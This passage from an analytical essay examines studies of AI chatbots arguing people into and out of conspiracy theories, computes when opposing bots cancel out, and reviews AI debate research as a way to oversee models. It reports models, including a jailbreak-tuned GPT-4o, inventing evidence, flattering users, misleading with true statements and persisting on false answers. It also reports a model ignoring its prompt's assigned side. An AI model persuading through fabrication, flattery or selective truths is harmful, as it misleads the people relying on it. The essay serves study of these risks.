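Checking a single claim can therefore be very informative. But in Study 3, where the model had to use accurate arguments, the same calculation gives only 60 per cent (5.9 against 4.0). Checking individual claims is a weak defence against a model that misleads people with true statements.

Listeners might also notice when a persuader runs out of things to say. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* points out that falling silent suggests a person has no evidence left, so continuing to argue is at least weak evidence for that person's side. Chatbots weaken this signal because a model that may invent evidence never runs out. In the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 never gave up, even when defending a false answer.

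Jones and colleagues also found that models arguing for true answers used mathematics and general scientific principles more often, while models arguing for false ones more often began by granting the other person's point ("I get why you'd think that, but..."). These differences in style could serve as clues, but a deployer could tell a model to imitate the more trustworthy style. Flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with successful persuasion, but it doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct. The researchers didn't randomly assign flattery, so it may not have caused the success.

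### When persuaders argue on both sides

Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that AI persuasion will have little overall effect because the two sides cancel out. Simple arithmetic on the averages from Costello and colleagues' bunking studies gives a rough estimate of when they would, though Costello and colleagues don't make this calculation.

Suppose that many undecided people each talk to one chatbot about a false conspiracy theory. A share q of the chatbots argue for the truth and lower belief by D points, and the rest argue for the theory and raise belief by B points. Average belief moves towards the truth if

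q × D > (1 − q) × B, which means q > B / (B + D).

The figures from Study 1 give a threshold of 13.6 / (13.6 + 12.1), or about 53 per cent. Those from Study 3 give 4.55 / (4.55 + 10.98), or about 29 per cent.

| Model | Rise from bunking (B) | Fall from debunking (D) | Share that must argue for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuned GPT-4o (Study 1) | 13.6 | 12.1 | 53% |
| Standard GPT-4o (Study 2) | 11.9 | 12.9 | 48% |
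| GPT-4o, truth constraint (Study 3) | 4.55 | 10.98 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Study 4) | 23.2 | 17.1 | 58% |
| Grok 4 (Study 4) | 20.9 | 18.5 | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Study 4) | 16.1 | 25.3 | 39% |

GPT-5.2 has no threshold because it lowered belief even when its instructions were to raise it.

Most of these thresholds are close to half, and the measurements aren't precise enough to tell 48 per cent from 53. The thresholds could also be off because there was no control group. If undecided people's ratings fall by 1.4 points without any persuasion, as believers' ratings did in *Just the facts*, then bunking in Study 1 actually raised belief by 15.0 points, debunking lowered it by 10.7, and the threshold is 58 per cent.

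The calculation also assumes that everyone has one conversation of similar length, that nobody chooses a chatbot because it agrees with them, and that both effects fade at the same rate. People probably do choose chatbots that agree with them, and someone who already suspects a cover-up is more likely to open one marketed as uncensored. Because the threshold is a share of conversations, one popular chatbot could matter more than hundreds that few people use.

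The threshold also assumes that both sides are equally skilled. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have a stronger case. If the bunkers had Claude Opus 4.6 and the debunkers had the standard GPT-4o, the threshold would be 23.2 / (23.2 + 12.9), or 64 per cent. This comparison mixes separate samples, but it shows how much a better model might help.

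Even if the effects of the two sides cancel out on average, they can still change what each person believes. With the figures from Study 1, two people who both start at 55 would end up at about 69 and 43, depending on which chatbot they talked to. The average would hardly change, but people who had agreed would now disagree.

### Reasons to think the truth still has an edge

Many psychologists would disagree that people simply believe whichever persuader reaches them first. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, cited by both Costello and colleagues and Jones and colleagues, argues that people are far from gullible because they compare what they hear with what they already believe, judge whether the speaker is competent and honest, and weigh the reasons on offer.

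The bunking results don't refute this account, because undecided people have little to base these checks on. They have few firm beliefs to compare a claim with and no particular reason to suspect the chatbot, and it gives them plausible arguments whichever side it takes. People with relevant beliefs resist better, and in the puzzle experiments truth had an advantage only with confident people.

But that advantage provides little evidence for someone who has just changed their mind. At 90 per cent confidence, the models persuaded an estimated 77 per cent of the people who were wrong and 60 per cent of those who were right. If equal numbers start out right and wrong, the share of converts who end up with the true answer is

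77 / (77 + 60) ≈ 56 per cent.

At 50 per cent confidence, it is 50 per cent. In the experiment that compared GPT-5 with human advisers, the same calculation gives 55 per cent for GPT-5 and 66 per cent for the humans. Being persuaded by a person was a better sign of truth than being persuaded by GPT-5, but the sample was too small to establish the difference.

Another tradition in psychology, associated with Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, holds that people weigh the quality of arguments when they are willing and able to think hard, and otherwise rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise. Based on this, Jones and colleagues predicted that an adviser with a bad record would make people think harder, which would increase the advantage for truth. Their results didn't support this. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each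 standard deviation on a scale of that enjoyment, but people who rated themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were not.

The size of a change in belief may be a better clue to whether the conclusion is true than the fact that belief changed. Of the people in Study 1 whose belief moved by 40 points or more, about 70 per cent had heard the case against the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes in belief.

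The scale may explain part of this. Ratings started between 25 and 75. People who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points, and people who started below 40 could not fall by that much. The average starting rating was 55, so the limit on rises probably affected more people than the limit on falls.

The results on sharing are more encouraging, because debunking changed what people would post much more than bunking did. Pro-conspiracy posts fell by 23.9 points after debunking and rose by about 7 after bunking. With these figures, the formula gives a threshold of 23 per cent, so pro-conspiracy posts could fall overall even if bunkers had three-quarters of the conversations. Costello and colleagues similarly conclude that debunking may have the advantage where the two kinds of bot compete, although nobody published the posts.

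Bunking and debunking looked alike before correction, but correction undid only the effect of bunking.

### Hearing one side or both

In another essay, Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon". *Asymmetric Weapons*, a page on the reasoning forum LessWrong, defines this as a weapon that is inherently more powerful for one side of a conflict. He thought debate favours whoever is right if conditions are ideal and everyone is charitable, but he doubted that such conditions ever occur. This can be reconciled with his advice about the Bronze Age, because a debate has an opponent who can point out what is wrong with an argument, while someone listening to a single enthusiast has only their own knowledge.

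AI safety researchers have tested the idea because they want to know how people could supervise machines that know more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, assuming that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Experiments usually compare this kind of debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

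The early results were mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help judges answer questions about a text. Later experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. When Kenton and colleagues removed that arrangement in 2024, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered on their own.

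#### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject closer to conspiracy theories. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. They rated a claim true or false, questioned either one GPT-4o adviser or two opposing ones over three rounds, and then rated it again. The models had reference sources and had to cite them.

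Judges who heard both sides improved from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent correct. With a single adviser, accuracy slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, even though true arguments were more persuasive than false ones. When the adviser was right and the judge was wrong, the judge switched to the correct answer 75 per cent of the time. When the adviser was wrong and the judge was right, the judge gave up the correct answer 51 per cent of the time. But the second case came up in 140 sessions and the first in only 83, so the adviser led judges to drop about 71 correct answers and fix about 62 wrong ones.

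The difference was greatest for unsure judges, who most resemble the participants in the bunking studies. Among judges whose initial confidence was 40 or lower on a 100-point scale, 41 per cent of those who began with the correct answer switched to the wrong one after hearing a single adviser, compared with 12 per cent after a debate between two advisers. Final accuracy in this group was 56 per cent with a single adviser and 77 per cent with a debate. This suggests that an opponent can supply the knowledge that unsure people lack, but the groups were small and each judge took part in many sessions. Sceptics were not misled significantly less often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser.

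#### Debates without sources

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no privileged sources. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the false claim described exploratory research, which fits the mistaken belief that such aircraft never existed, and the true claim described restrictions on an existing market. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each. Each participant judged only one claim.

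Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with a single adviser. Judging by these percentages, there were only about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. The single-adviser result fits the argument from symmetry, that an adviser that is right half the time and equally convincing either way changes many minds without making people more accurate on average.

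Taking a vote among several judges worked even better, raising accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Replacing human judges with models gave much less reliable results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also gave copies of one model conflicting beliefs and had them deliberate in groups of three. When only one copy held the correct view, it gave that view up 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent when only one copy held the wrong view. The pattern reversed in groups of different models. The researchers suggest that false positions may be more persuasive among identical judges, but also that the copies with false beliefs may have held them more firmly. A second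 copy of the same chatbot may therefore be a poor check on the first.

#### What debate can't guarantee

Both studies had the same model argue each side, so neither shows what happens when the side arguing for the falsehood has the better model. The citations in one study and the word limit in the other also made it harder for a persuader to overwhelm people with invented facts. Debate might help judges less if both sides could fabricate as freely as the models in Study 1.

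*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their beliefs, as measured before the debate. This supports the suspicion, also raised by GPT-5's results in the puzzle experiments, that models that seem better at arguing for the truth are really better at arguing for their default answer.

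In the 2025 experiments, the second debater also had an advantage when debaters took turns. In the bunking studies, the correction always came second. Someone who talked to a debunking chatbot first and a bunking one afterwards might end up believing the theory.

### Who writes the instructions

Debunking chatbots still deserve the praise they have received, but for being accurate and not just persuasive, since chatbots can also argue people into conspiracy theories. In three of the four bunking studies, the researchers used the same prompt for bunking and debunking, except for whether it told the model to argue that the theory was true or false. A large fall in belief shows that a chatbot is persuasive, but a chatbot could produce the same fall by talking people out of a true theory. The 2024 debunking study was good news because the model used accurate claims against theories that were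 mostly false.

An organisation that offers such a chatbot is therefore asking people to trust its choice of which claims to argue against, as well as its technology. A health agency that uses it against well-documented falsehoods deserves that trust more than a government that uses it against reports of its own wrongdoing. People can't tell the two apart by how convincing the chatbot is. They could learn more from a published system prompt, or from outside fact-checkers who can read the conversations.

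Openness also affects whether persuasion is legitimate. Jones and Bergen distinguish rational persuasion, which uses reasons that anyone can examine, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses. Someone persuaded by reasons can later endorse the change, while someone manipulated feels "played". People can endorse being persuaded by an honest debunking chatbot, but only if they can find out what its instructions were. Most people can't check a dozen claims in five minutes, so even accurate facts persuade them partly through trust.

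A truth constraint doesn't remove the dependence on whoever writes the instructions. The threshold of 29 per cent in Study 3 assumes that both sides obey the constraint, but an operator who wants to spread a conspiracy theory has no reason to include it. If the debunkers follow it and the bunkers don't, the relevant effects are a fall of 10.98 points and the 11.9-point rise from Study 2, and the threshold is

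11.9 / (11.9 + 10.98) ≈ 52 per cent.

The constraint therefore has to be somewhere the operator can't remove it. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory whatever the prompt told it to do, which suggests that a developer can build such a constraint into a model. The company that trains the model, rather than the one that deploys it, would then choose which side the model argues. A developer that was wrong about a theory, or wanted to hide something, could make the model argue against the truth.
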